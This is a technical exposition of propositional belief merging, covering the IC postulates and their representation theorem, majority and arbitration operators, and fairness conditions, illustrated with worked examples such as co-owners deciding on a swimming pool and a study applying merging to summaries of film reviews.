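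These classes describe the worst case, and modern solvers handle many practical cases well. Konieczny and colleagues translate merging into SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a model. Like the renaming method of Delgrande and Schaub, the translation gives each source its own copy of the atomic propositions. Extra variables mark where a copy differs from the common version. A solver finds the minimum score, and the program then adds the requirement that the score equal it. The resulting formula is of moderate size and has the same consequences in the original vocabulary as the merged base. The hard optimisation is done only once, and every later query is an ordinary coNP problem.

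There were no benchmarks from real merging applications, so Konieczny and colleagues built 150 instances from a university timetabling problem. Hard requirements, such as not double-booking a room, formed the constraint, which had between 1,040 and 1,360 variables. Each of 5 to 15 curricula was a source whose beliefs were its preferences, such as keeping a course in one room. With sum as the aggregation function, the program solved every instance within 212 seconds. The other functions were slower because they usually needed several rounds of optimisation. With 15 curricula, Hamming distance and a limit of 900 seconds, the program solved 18 of 25 instances using Gmax and 8 using Gmin. With an hour per instance, it solved 148 of the 150 using Gmax and 135 using Gmin.

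The previous implementation of distance-based merging handled about 20 variables. When Konieczny and colleagues tried its method of representing formulas on the 150 new benchmarks, it ran out of memory on all of them. The penalties for breaking each preference were arbitrary, so the experiment measures speed and does not show that the merged timetables were good.

### Merging rules without leaving the language of rules

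Another way to keep reasoning fast is to restrict the language to Horn clauses. A *Horn clause* is a disjunction in which at most one atomic proposition appears without a negation. Horn clauses can express facts, rules such as "if a and b then c", and prohibitions such as "not both a and b". The restriction also suits people who supply a set of rules, since they usually expect rules in return.

Distance-based merging of Horn knowledge bases can produce a result that is not Horn. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (Creignou, Papini and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one source believes a, another believes b, and the constraint forbids both together. The interpretation 00 is at distance 1 from both sources, while 10 and 01 each satisfy one source and are at distance 1 from the other. Sum and Gmax both select 10 and 01, so the merged result is that exactly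 one of a and b is true. No set of Horn clauses can express this, because whenever two interpretations satisfy a Horn formula, so does the interpretation in which only the atoms true in both are true. Here that interpretation is 00, which was not selected.

Creignou and colleagues propose three repairs:

- **Closure** adds the missing interpretations. In the example it adds 00, which leaves only the constraint, so the group no longer believes that either a or b is true.
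- **Minimum** keeps a single interpretation, the earliest in an order fixed in advance. If 10 comes before 01, the group accepts a and rejects b, though the sources were evenly matched.
- **A mixture** uses closure if at least one source allows one of the selected interpretations, and minimum otherwise. Here it gives the same result as closure.

All three repairs preserve the postulates IC0 to IC3 but lose some of the others. Minimum violates IC4, which forbids preference for one of two sources, and closure violates it when the original operator uses Hamming distance and Gmax. Closure and the mixture both violate IC5. For Hamming or drastic distance with sum or Gmax, Creignou and colleagues prove that no repair satisfies IC6 and IC8 in the Horn language. The same holds for formulas whose clauses contain at most two atomic propositions each, although that language can express "exactly one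 of a and b". A designer who wants both fast rules and all nine postulates therefore needs a different operator.

### Merging film reviews for a language model

When the sources judge only a few points, a computer can check every interpretation. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) use merging this way in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* to help language models summarise conflicting film reviews. They are concerned that a model summarising many opinions at once tends to smooth over disagreement.

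The test set contains 914 films with an average of 94 short reviews each. A language model extracts each critic's view of seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Each view becomes a number from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The merging step compares all 128 combinations of positive and negative verdicts with the critics' scores and adds up the differences, which equal the Hamming distance when every score is 0 or 1. It selects the combination with the lowest total, averaging any ties. A language model then turns each verdict into a sentence and the sentences into a summary.

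Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with two methods that leave the aggregation to the language model. Fusion-of-N asks the model to fuse all the reviews into one summary, and question-answering prompts lead it through a series of questions first. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of ten on five criteria. The scores for contrast preservation, meaning how clearly a summary expresses disagreement, were as follows:

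| Model writing the summary | Fusion-of-N | Question-answering | Merging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |

The choice of model hardly matters with merging. The two Llama models gain the most, but better handling of disagreement may explain only part of their gains. For the film *The Words*, both responded to the fusion prompt with programming code or instructions instead of a summary, and seven ready-made verdicts are a much easier input than dozens of reviews.

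No constraint connects the seven aspects, so the merging step minimizes the total distance by choosing, for each aspect separately, the verdict closer to the critics' average. If the scores are all 0 or 1, this is a majority vote on each aspect. A plot that 48 of 94 critics praised receives the same verdict as one that all of them praised, and only an exact tie gives an intermediate verdict. The final summary can contrast good visuals with a weak plot, but it contains almost no information about disagreement among critics over the same aspect. This makes the high scores for contrast preservation hard to interpret. Aghaebe and colleagues also inspected the summaries of 50 films themselves and found the same pattern as in the automatic grades, but they had chosen films on which the methods' grades clearly differed.

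GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, scored lower on this criterion when it fused the merged verdicts (5.35) than when it fused the reviews directly (6.66).

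## The postulates for merging and the theorem behind them

One way to choose between merging operators without looking at a particular case is to list the conditions any reasonable operator should meet and work out which operators meet them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez did this with nine postulates, IC0 to IC8, some of which Revesz had proposed earlier.

In the table below, φ ⊨ ψ means that ψ follows from φ, and φ ≡ ψ means that they have the same models. ∧E is the conjunction of all the bases in the profile E. E₁ ⊔ E₂ is the profile that contains all the bases of E₁ and E₂, repetitions included. Two profiles are equivalent if we can pair their bases one to one so that the bases in each pair are logically equivalent.

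| Demand | Postulate | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful and consistent result | IC0 | Δ_μ(E) ⊨ μ |
| | IC1 | If μ is consistent, then Δ_μ(E) is consistent |
| | IC3 | If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δ_μ₁(E₁) ≡ Δ_μ₂(E₂) |
| No loss without conflict | IC2 | If ∧E ∧ μ is consistent, then Δ_μ(E) ≡ ∧E ∧ μ |
| A stable notion of closeness | IC7 | Δ_μ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ ⊨ Δ_(μ₁∧μ₂)(E) |
| | IC8 | If Δ_μ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ is consistent, then Δ_(μ₁∧μ₂)(E) ⊨ Δ_μ₁(E) |
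| Fair treatment of sources and groups | IC4 | If K₁ ⊨ μ and K₂ ⊨ μ, then Δ_μ({K₁, K₂}) is consistent with K₁ exactly when it is consistent with K₂ |
| | IC5 | Δ_μ(E₁) ∧ Δ_μ(E₂) ⊨ Δ_μ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) |
| | IC6 | If Δ_μ(E₁) ∧ Δ_μ(E₂) is consistent, then Δ_μ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δ_μ(E₁) ∧ Δ_μ(E₂) |

### What the postulates require

IC0 requires the result to satisfy the constraint, and IC1 requires it to be consistent whenever the constraint is. The formula-based operator C3 fails IC0 because it never adds the constraint to its result, and it fails IC1 because it returned a contradiction in the city council example. IC3 requires that the result not depend on how the bases and the constraint are worded.

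Under IC2, when the knowledge bases are consistent with each other and with the constraints, merging combines them all and adds nothing else. For example, if one witness says that the vehicle was red, another says that it was a van, and nothing rules out a red van, the group believes that it was a red van.

IC7 and IC8 apply when the constraint becomes tighter. Suppose the suspects are Ann, Bob, Carl, Dora and Emil, and the merged testimony leaves only Ann and Bob. Fingerprints then clear Bob and Carl. IC7 requires that Ann remain a suspect, and IC8 requires that Dora and Emil stay excluded as long as Ann remains. If the fingerprints had cleared both Ann and Bob, neither postulate would determine who the new suspects are.

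When the bases of two sources both respect the constraint, IC4 requires the merged result to be compatible with both or with neither. The second case allows a compromise that matches neither base exactly. In *DA2 merging operators*, Konieczny and colleagues describe IC4 as a strong demand for impartiality, and it excludes any operator that trusts one source more than another.

IC5 and IC6 apply when two groups join. Suppose one team of investigators concludes that a burglary took place on Monday or Tuesday, and another concludes that it was Tuesday or Wednesday. IC5 requires the joint team to keep Tuesday as a possibility, and IC6 requires it to rule out every other day.

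Six of the nine postulates (IC0 to IC3, IC7 and IC8) come from belief revision and express minimal change for a single body of beliefs. IC4, IC5 and IC6 are social because they compare the treatment of different sources or groups, but IC6 also enforces minimal change in some cases. Consider an operator that returns the conjunction of the bases and the constraint when this is consistent, and only the constraint otherwise. Konieczny and colleagues show that this operator violates only IC6. Suppose one source believes a, another believes not-a, and a third believes b. The operator gives up b, although no source disputes it. IC6 forbids this because the two conflicting sources leave b open and the third accepts it, so all three together must accept it. Even so, an operator can satisfy all nine postulates and still drop a belief that every source holds.

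### The representation theorem

Satisfying nine conditions one by one is an awkward way to design an operator. Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that every operator that satisfies them works by ranking interpretations. An assignment gives each profile E a ranking ≤_E of all interpretations, with ties allowed, where ω ≤_E ω′ means that ω is at least as close to the sources as ω′. The assignment is *syncretic* if it meets six conditions:

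1. If ω and ω′ both satisfy every base in E, they tie.
2. If ω satisfies every base in E and ω′ does not, ω is closer.
3. Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
4. In the ranking for two bases K and K′, for every model of K there is a model of K′ that is at least as close.
5. If ω is at least as close as ω′ for E₁ and for E₂, it is at least as close for E₁ ⊔ E₂.
6. If ω is closer than ω′ for E₁ and at least as close for E₂, it is closer for E₁ ⊔ E₂.

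The theorem says that a merging operator satisfies IC0 to IC8 exactly when there is a syncretic assignment such that, for every profile E and constraint μ,

mod(Δ_μ(E)) = min(mod(μ), ≤_E)

The models of the merged base are the permitted interpretations closest to the sources. The ranking depends on the profile but not on the constraint, so a designer can choose it without knowing the constraint. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem for revision has the same form, with a ranking for each base instead of each profile. Conditions 5 and 6 resemble the Pareto conditions of voting theory, which require a group to prefer an option that some members prefer and none opposes. One further condition on the rankings characterises majority operators, and another characterises arbitration operators.

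### Recovering the ranking from the results

One direction of the proof starts from a syncretic assignment and checks the postulates, which is mostly routine. Checking IC4 shows why the postulate assumes that K′ entails the constraint. Suppose the result contains a model of K. By condition 4, some model of K′ is at least as close. That model satisfies the constraint because K′ entails it, so it also belongs to the result.

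The other half of the proof starts with an operator that satisfies the postulates and constructs a ranking from it. For a profile E, ω ≤_E ω′ holds if ω is a model of the result of merging E under a constraint whose only models are ω and ω′. The postulates imply that this relation has all the required properties.

- IC0 and IC1 make any two interpretations comparable, because the result must contain at least one of the two and nothing else.
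- IC7 and IC8 make the ranking transitive. Suppose ω₁ ≤ ω₂ and ω₂ ≤ ω₃, but ω₃ is strictly closer than ω₁. Merge under a constraint that allows all three. The result cannot contain ω₁, because by IC7 ω₁ would then survive when the constraint narrows to ω₁ and ω₃. It cannot contain ω₂ either. If it did, narrowing the constraint to ω₁ and ω₂ would leave only ω₂, since IC8 does not let ω₁ back in, and this contradicts ω₁ ≤ ω₂. The same argument with ω₂ and ω₃ excludes ω₃. The result is then empty, which IC1 forbids.
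- IC7 and IC8 also extend the ranking to larger constraints. An interpretation in the result survives when the constraint narrows to it and any permitted rival, so it is at least as close as every rival. An interpretation outside the result loses to any interpretation in it, so it is not among the closest.
- IC2 gives conditions 1 and 2, and IC3 gives condition 3.
- IC4 gives condition 4. Merge K and K′ under the constraint "K or K′". If some model of K were closer than every model of K′, the result would be consistent with K but not with K′.
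- IC5 and IC6 give conditions 5 and 6. For condition 6, suppose only ω is in the result for E₁, and ω is also in the result for E₂, perhaps together with ω′. The two results overlap in ω alone, so by IC6 the joint result contains only ω.

The proof requires a formula whose only models are the two interpretations under comparison. Full propositional logic always has one, but the Horn language does not always, as the pair 10 and 01 showed. *Merging in the Horn Fragment* (Haret, Rümmele and Woltran, 2015) therefore has to strengthen the standard postulates to obtain a representation theorem for Horn bases. Belief update has the same problem, and *Representation Results for Belief Update in Closed Fragments of Propositional Logic* (Creignou, Haret and colleagues, 2026) has to rephrase and supplement its postulates because many restricted languages lack some connectives, often "or".

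For revision, *A General Katsuno-Mendelzon-Style Characterization of AGM Belief Base Revision* (2021) extends the ranking theorem to all monotonic logics, in which extra premises never cancel a conclusion. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that some base in the language describe exactly the closest models of the new information. The postulate that wording makes no difference can be dropped, along with the matching condition on rankings, and the theorem still holds. Insensitivity to wording is therefore separate from choosing the closest models.

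### Merging a single base

When an operator that satisfies the IC postulates merges a single base under μ, the result is an AGM revision of that base by μ. This is because, with only one base, IC0 to IC3, IC7 and IC8 become the six conditions in which Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates. Conditions 1 to 3 on the rankings likewise reduce to those in their theorem.

The reverse does not hold, because IC4 also limits how a single source may revise its beliefs. Let X, Y and Z be complete bases whose only models are the interpretations x, y and z respectively. AGM revision allows any ranking of the other two interpretations for each base. Suppose that y is closer than z for X, z is closer than x for Y, and x is closer than y for Z. When X and Y merge, IC4 makes x and y tie. Adding Z breaks the tie in favour of x, so x beats y for the group of three. By the same reasoning, y beats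 z and z beats x. No ranking can contain such a cycle, so no IC merging operator can revise X, Y and Z in these ways. A symmetric distance d never produces these preferences, since it would need d(x, y) < d(x, z) < d(y, z) < d(x, y).

Merging also resembles revision in that it can disregard some of the possibilities a base leaves open. Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate this with a couple buying a car. Mary wants a small car that is neither German nor expensive. Peter would accept either a small, expensive German car or a large car that is neither German nor expensive. With Hamming distance, both sum and Gmax select a car that is neither German nor expensive and leave its size open. They would give the same result without Peter's German option, because it is further from Mary's wish than his other option.

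If Peter's base means that he will choose between the two later, ignoring the German car is a mistake. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's *confluence operators* avoid this by merging Mary's wish with each of Peter's options separately and pooling the results. Confluence is to merging what update is to revision, since update also changes each possible state of the world separately. With Hamming distance and Gmax, the pooled result adds two compromises, a small expensive car that isn't German and a small German car that isn't expensive. However, the counterparts of IC4, IC6 and IC8 apply only to complete bases.

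### Which combining functions satisfy the postulates

Distance-based operators satisfy IC0, IC1, IC2, IC7 and IC8 with any distance and any combining function, because they rank interpretations by a score that does not depend on the constraint. The other four postulates depend on the combining function f. Konieczny and colleagues proved in *DA2 merging operators* that a distance-based operator satisfies all nine exactly when f has three properties:

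- *Symmetry*: changing the order of the distances does not change the score.
- *Composition*: if f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ f(y₁, …, yₙ), then f(x₁, …, xₙ, z) ≤ f(y₁, …, yₙ, z).
- *Decomposition*: if f(x₁, …, xₙ, z) ≤ f(y₁, …, yₙ, z), then f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ f(y₁, …, yₙ).

The x's are the distances from one interpretation to the n sources, and the y's are the distances from another. The number z is the distance from either interpretation to a new source that is equally far from both. Composition means that adding this source cannot reverse the group's preference, which gives IC5. Decomposition means that adding it cannot turn a strict preference into a tie, which is the extra property that IC6 needs.

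Symmetry gives IC3 and IC4. For IC4, take two conflicting bases K₁ and K₂, and let m be the distance between their nearest models. The best score for a model of K₁ is f(0, m), and the best score for a model of K₂ is f(m, 0). These are equal by symmetry, so neither base has an advantage.

Everaere and colleagues describe the result as holding whatever the distance, and the "only if" half is true only when read that way. The drastic distance takes only the values zero and one, so a function that violates decomposition only for larger numbers would still satisfy all nine postulates when used with that distance.

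Sum has all three properties, since adding the same number to two totals does not change which is smaller. So does Gmax, because inserting the same number into two sorted lists does not change which list comes first. Max, the largest distance, lacks decomposition. A source at distance 2 from one interpretation and 1 from another prefers the second. If a source at distance 3 from both is added, max(2, 3) = max(1, 3) = 3, so the interpretations tie even though the added source has no preference between them.

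In the example of the bridge and the school, this is how max lost the undisputed belief that it snowed. Suppose a constraint requires the bridge to be closed and the school to be shut, leaving open only whether it snowed. Merging K₂ alone gives the result that it snowed. K₃, which contains only the belief that the bridge is open, is at distance 1 from both remaining interpretations. IC6 therefore requires that merging K₂ and K₃ also give the result that it snowed. Under max, both interpretations score 1, so the merged result doesn't settle whether it snowed.

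Max still satisfies a weaker version of IC6. If the results of two groups overlap, every interpretation in their joint result belongs to the result of at least one group. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call operators of this kind *quasi-merging* operators.

### Should forbidden states influence the result?

The nine postulates do not settle how the constraint should affect the reading of each base. *Belief Base Rationalization for Propositional Merging* (Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind, 2011) gives an example with a bulb and two switches. The bulb is lit exactly when both switches are in the same position, and it is lit now, so the constraint allows only 00 (both off) and 11 (both on). One source says the left switch is off, and another says both switches are on.

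| Source | Models (left, right) | Distance to 00 | Distance to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left switch off | 00, 01 | 0 | 1 |
| Both switches on | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2 | **1** |

With Hamming distance and sum, the merged result is that both switches are on. But 11 is at distance 1 from the report "left switch off" only because that report also allows 01, which is impossible while the bulb is lit. Konieczny and colleagues argue that impossible states should have no influence. If we first combine each report with the constraint, "left switch off" becomes "both switches off". Each of the two possible states is then at distance 0 from one report and 2 from the other, so the merged result allows both. IC4 permits the original result because "left switch off" does not entail the constraint. The combined report does entail it, so IC4 then requires a tie.

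Konieczny and colleagues turn the argument into a postulate, Ind, which says that adjusting every base to the constraint before merging must not change the result:

Δ_μ({K₁, …, Kₙ}) ≡ Δ_μ({K₁ ∧ μ, …, Kₙ ∧ μ})

This is close to the condition in voting theory that options not on the ballot should not affect the outcome.

The argument is strongest when the impossible states are artefacts of the encoding. For example, translating statements about time into propositional logic can produce states in which instant A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, which no source had in mind. The case of the switches is less clear. One source made one mistake if the true state is 11, while the other made two if it is 00. If mistakes about each switch are independent and unlikely, 11 is the better guess, and the source that mentioned only the left switch took no position on the right one.

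Adjusting the bases before merging can also violate IC8, even with Hamming distance and sum. Before anyone notices that the bulb is lit, there is no constraint, and the operator selects 01 and 11, which both have a total distance of 1. Once the lit bulb is noticed, the constraint allows only 00 and 11. Since 11 was already selected and is still allowed, IC8 rules out selecting anything new, but merging the adjusted bases also selects 00. The adjustment changes the distances whenever the constraint changes, so there is no longer one ranking for all constraints.

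Because bases can become contradictory once adjusted, Konieczny and colleagues add a tenth postulate, that merging only contradictory bases gives the constraint itself. They then prove that sum with the drastic distance is the only operator that satisfies all ten postulates and Ind.

Comparing interpretations two at a time shows why. Let the constraint allow only ω and ω′. After the adjustment, each base allows only ω, only ω′, both, or neither. Bases that allow both or neither make no difference. By IC4, a base that allows only ω and a base that allows only ω′ produce a tie, and by IC5 any number of such pairs still produces a tie. If any bases remain, they all allow only the same interpretation, and by IC6 that interpretation wins. The group therefore prefers whichever interpretation more bases allow, as under sum with the drastic distance.

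This brings back the weakness of the drastic distance shown in the example of the two witnesses to the open door and window. Both reports conflict with the constraint, so the adjustment makes both contradictory, and the merged result leaves out even what the witnesses agree on.

Konieczny and colleagues also tried to repair bases that conflict with the constraint instead of discarding them. In one version of the postulate, each base is revised by the constraint, and each source can have its own AGM revision operator. But the other postulates force each revision operator to return the constraint alone whenever it conflicts with the base. The only merging operator that satisfies all the postulates is again sum with the drastic distance.

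Repair by update contradicts the most basic postulates. Update moves each model of a base separately to a permitted state. In the switches example, 00 and 11 are permitted but 01 is not. The report "left switch off" allows 00 and 01, and IC2 requires the result to be 00, so update must move 01 only to 00. The report "right switch on" allows 01 and 11, and IC2 requires the result to be 11, so update must move 01 only to 11. The same source could have made either report, and no single update operator can move 01 only to 00 and also only to 11.

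## Majority against fairness

Minimising the group's total loss, as sum does, and protecting its worst-off member, as Gmax does, can lead to opposite decisions, as an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez shows. The co-owners of a block of flats are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more of these will raise the rent significantly. The owners have goals instead of beliefs, but merging treats the two alike:

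- Owners 1 and 2 want all three projects and do not mind the rent.
- Owner 3 wants nothing built and no rent increase.
- Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park but no rent increase.

With the atomic propositions in the order pool, tennis court, car park, rent increase, K₁ and K₂ have the models 1110 and 1111, K₃ has 0000, and K₄ has 0110 and 1110. The constraint excludes 0110, 1010, 1100 and 1110, where two or more projects go ahead without a rent increase. These are the Hamming distances for the other twelve states, with the lowest scores in bold:

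| State | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | K₄ | Sum | Sum of squares | Gmax list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| 0001 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 28 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 0010 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | **10** | **2, 2, 1, 1** |
| 0011 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 0100 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | **10** | **2, 2, 1, 1** |
| 0101 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 0111 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
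| 1000 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 1001 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 3, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| 1111 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | **5** | 17 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |

Sum selects 1111, so the owners build everything and the rent goes up. The total distance is 5, but 4 of that comes from owner 3, who loses on every point. Gmax selects 0010 and 0100, so the owners build either the tennis court or the car park, and the rent stays as it is. This raises the total distance to 6 but halves the largest distance, from 4 to 2. Minimising the largest distance alone would also allow 0011 and 0101, in which the rent goes up although the owners build only one thing.

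### The postulates Maj and Arb

Konieczny and Pino Pérez express the difference in two further postulates. An IC merging operator is a majority operator if it satisfies Maj, where E₂ⁿ stands for n copies of the profile E₂:

(Maj) For some n, Δ_μ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊨ Δ_μ(E₂)

In terms of rankings, if ω is closer than ω′ for E₂, then adding enough copies of E₂ makes ω closer than ω′ for the joint group. Maj sets no limit on how many copies this takes, and it does not require that a group with more than half of the members prevail. Under Sum, everything is built although only two of the four owners want that.

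We can test Maj on sum by counting owner 3 several times. With two copies, the result shrinks to a tennis court alone or a car park alone, each with a total of 7. With three copies, building nothing ties with these two at 8. With four copies, building nothing is the only result, with a total of 8 against 9 for the other two.

Gmax fails the same test. Each further copy of owner 1 adds a 0 to the list for 1111 and a 2 to the list for 0010. The list for 1111 still begins with 4 and the list for 0010 with 2, so 0010 still ranks above 1111, and no number of copies restores the decision to build everything.

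An arbitration operator is an IC merging operator that satisfies Arb:

(Arb) If Δ_μ₁(K₁) ≡ Δ_μ₂(K₂), Δ_(μ₁↔¬μ₂)({K₁, K₂}) ≡ (μ₁ ↔ ¬μ₂), μ₁ ⊭ μ₂ and μ₂ ⊭ μ₁, then Δ_(μ₁∨μ₂)({K₁, K₂}) ≡ Δ_μ₁(K₁)

The fairness condition can also be stated in terms of rankings. If ω is ahead of ω′ in the ranking for K₁ and ahead of ω″ in the ranking for K₂, and ω′ and ω″ are tied in the ranking for K₁ and K₂ together, then ω must be ahead of both in that combined ranking.

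In *Sur la modélisation de la concertation entre agents*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate this with two friends who missed a football match between the reds and the yellows. Tom has heard the reds played very well, so he thinks a red win most plausible, then a draw, then a yellow win. David has heard the yellows are now favourites for the championship, so he ranks the results the other way round. Together they find the two wins equally plausible. Tom ranks the draw above a yellow win and David ranks it above a red win, so Arb requires them to settle on a draw.

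Two atomic propositions can represent the match: "the reds did not lose" and "the yellows did not lose". A red win is 10, a draw is 11 and a yellow win is 01. If Tom's base is 10 and David's is 01, all three results have a total Hamming distance of 2. Sum therefore selects all three, which violates Arb. Gmax selects only the draw, because (1, 1) is lexicographically smaller than (2, 0).

### A scale between sum and Gmax

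Squaring the distances before adding them reverses the co-owners' decision. Building everything now scores 17, while building only the tennis court or only the car park scores 10. The decision changes when the exponent on the distances passes about 1.27.

Summing powers of distances gives a majority operator whatever the exponent. The square of a Hamming distance counts as a distance in merging, so summing squares is just sum with a different distance, and sum satisfies Maj with any distance. A higher exponent only raises the number of supporters needed. Against owners 3 and 4, building everything wins outright with two copies of owner 1 under sum, eight under squares and 38 under cubes.

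Summing high powers of the distances can also satisfy Arb. Suppose two sources disagree about four propositions, and a compromise is at distance 3 from each. With squares, the compromise scores 9 + 9 = 18 and loses to either source's own view, which scores 16, but with cubes it wins by 54 to 64. For any exponent, a large enough vocabulary allows a similar case in which the compromise loses. But if there are only four atomic propositions, no distance exceeds 4, and cubes rank every pair of distances as Gmax does. Since Arb concerns only two sources, the sum of cubes then satisfies both Maj and Arb. This fits a result in Konieczny and Pino Pérez's paper that, in the finite case, a family of non-trivial operators belongs to both the majority and arbitration classes.

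With the drastic distance, sum and Gmax are the same operator, which satisfies Maj because sum does and Arb because Gmax does. Arb is a weak condition here, because a source can rank ω ahead of another state only if ω satisfies that source completely. The compromise in Arb is then a state that already satisfies both sources. In the co-owners' case, the operator selects 1111, where everything is built, since this state satisfies two owners and every other permitted state satisfies at most one. An arbitration operator can therefore leave one member with nothing they wanted.

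### Conditions from welfare economics

Arb directly concerns only two sources, and IC5 and IC6 extend its effects to larger groups. In *On Egalitarian Belief Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014) looked for fairness conditions that apply to groups of any size and borrowed two from welfare economics.

*Sen–Hammond equity* concerns two states that differ for only two sources, one of which is worse off than the other in both states. The state that is better for the worse-off source must be at least as good for the group. Suppose four possible sites for a bus stop are spaced evenly along a road, but only sites 1 and 2 are available. One resident wants site 1 or site 3, and another wants site 4. Site 1 is at distances 0 and 3 from what the two residents want, and site 2 is at distances 1 and 2. The second resident is worse off either way, so site 2 must be at least as good. Arb does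 not settle this case, since neither site is a compromise between two equally ranked alternatives. Sum gives a tie, and Gmax selects site 2.

The size of the gain makes no difference under Sen–Hammond equity. The condition ranks (5, 6) at least as high as (0, 7), although one source loses five units so that the other can gain one. Everaere and colleagues prove that among IC operators based on a distance and a strictly increasing combining function, only Gmax satisfies it. Any such operator that satisfies the condition must rank (5, 5) above (6, 0), because (5.8, 5.4) is at least as good as (6, 0) under the condition, and (5, 5) is better for both sources than (5.8, 5.4).

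However, the proof relies on fractional distances, and Hamming distances are whole numbers. With four atomic propositions, squares also satisfy the condition, since the closest comparison is 2² + 3² = 13 against 4² = 16. The theorem is therefore correct only for functions that must satisfy the condition for all distances.

The *Pigou–Dalton* condition is less demanding. It requires a state to become strictly better when one source gives up exactly as much as a worse-off source gains, without becoming the worse-off of the two. For example, the distances (10, 8, 8, 12, 12) must beat (10, 8, 5, 12, 15). Gmax satisfies the condition. Gmin does not, and neither does sum, because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. The sum of squares also satisfies it, since 8² + 12² = 208 is less than 5² + 15² = 250. An operator can therefore satisfy all nine IC postulates, Maj and Pigou–Dalton.

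Everaere and colleagues also weaken IC5 and IC6 so that they apply only when individual sources agree, not whenever two groups do. Any operator that uses a distance and a strictly increasing combining function satisfies the weaker postulates, which also allow two new families of operators.

One family of operators uses a generalised median. For a chosen fraction k, it sorts each state's distances from smallest to largest and compares states by the distance a fraction k of the way along, rounded up. With four co-owners and k = 0.75, this is the third-smallest distance, which is 1 for 1111 and 0111 and larger for every other state. The *leximedian* breaks the tie by removing that distance and repeating the comparison, which selects 0111, meaning a tennis court, a car park and a rent increase. Without the tie-break, the median can violate even IC2. For example, if one source allows only 00 and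 two others allow 00 and 01, both states have a median distance of 0, although only 00 satisfies all three sources.

The leximedian satisfies Arb when k is greater than one half. Everaere and colleagues also include k = 0.5, but with two sources their definition then uses the smaller distance, which favours the extremes. Even above one half, the leximedian fails Pigou–Dalton. With k = 0.75, for example, it ranks the distances (0, 4, 4, 7) above the more even (0, 4, 5, 6).

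The other family is based on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. It subtracts each distance from the largest possible distance to get a satisfaction, sorts the satisfactions from lowest to highest, and adds up their running totals. For 0010, the satisfactions 2, 2, 3 and 3 give running totals of 2, 4, 7 and 10, which sum to 23. For 1111, the satisfactions 0, 3, 4 and 4 give 0, 3, 7 and 11, which sum to 21. The higher score wins, so the owners build only the tennis court or only the car park. The worst-off owner's satisfaction enters all four running totals, while the best-off owner's enters only one. This operator satisfies Pigou–Dalton but not Sen–Hammond equity. Summing squared distances also satisfies Pigou–Dalton and keeps all nine IC postulates, so Pigou–Dalton alone doesn't justify giving up IC5 and IC6.

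### Multiplying instead of adding

Welfare economists often regard the product of people's utilities, known as *Nash welfare*, as fairer than the sum. In *Weighted Merging Operators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2024) tried using the product in merging. They add 1 to each distance before multiplying, so that a single 0 does not make the whole product 0, and select the state with the smallest product. They were surprised to find that the result was not more equal. In the co-owners' case, the product is 5 × 2 = 10 for building everything and 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 for building only the tennis court, so the operator chooses to build everything.

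They then replaced each distance with a utility, defined as the largest possible distance plus 1, minus the actual distance, and selected the outcomes with the largest product of utilities. Building everything now scores 5 × 5 × 1 × 4 = 100, and building only the tennis court scores 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144. This operator satisfies Pigou–Dalton and Maj but not Arb.

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, which explains the difference. Multiplying distances amounts to adding log(d + 1), which grows more and more slowly, so a source that is already far from the result adds little to the total if the result moves further away. Multiplying utilities amounts to adding a penalty that grows faster and faster with distance, as squares do. Everaere and colleagues leave open whether utilities yield new operators or only describe distance-based ones differently. When all sources have equal weight,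 the product of utilities is the sum operator with a different distance.

In this table, "no" means that the operator violates the condition in at least some cases:

| Operator with Hamming distance | IC0 to IC8 | Maj | Arb | Pigou–Dalton | Sen–Hammond | What the co-owners build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | no | no | no | Everything |
| Product of distances | yes | yes | no | no | no | Everything |
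| Leximedian, k = 0.75 | no | no | yes | no | no | Tennis court and car park |
| Running totals | no | no | no | yes | no | Tennis court or car park |
| Product of utilities | yes | yes | no | yes | no | Tennis court or car park |
| Sum of squares | yes | yes | no | yes | no | Tennis court or car park |
| Gmax | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | Tennis court or car park |

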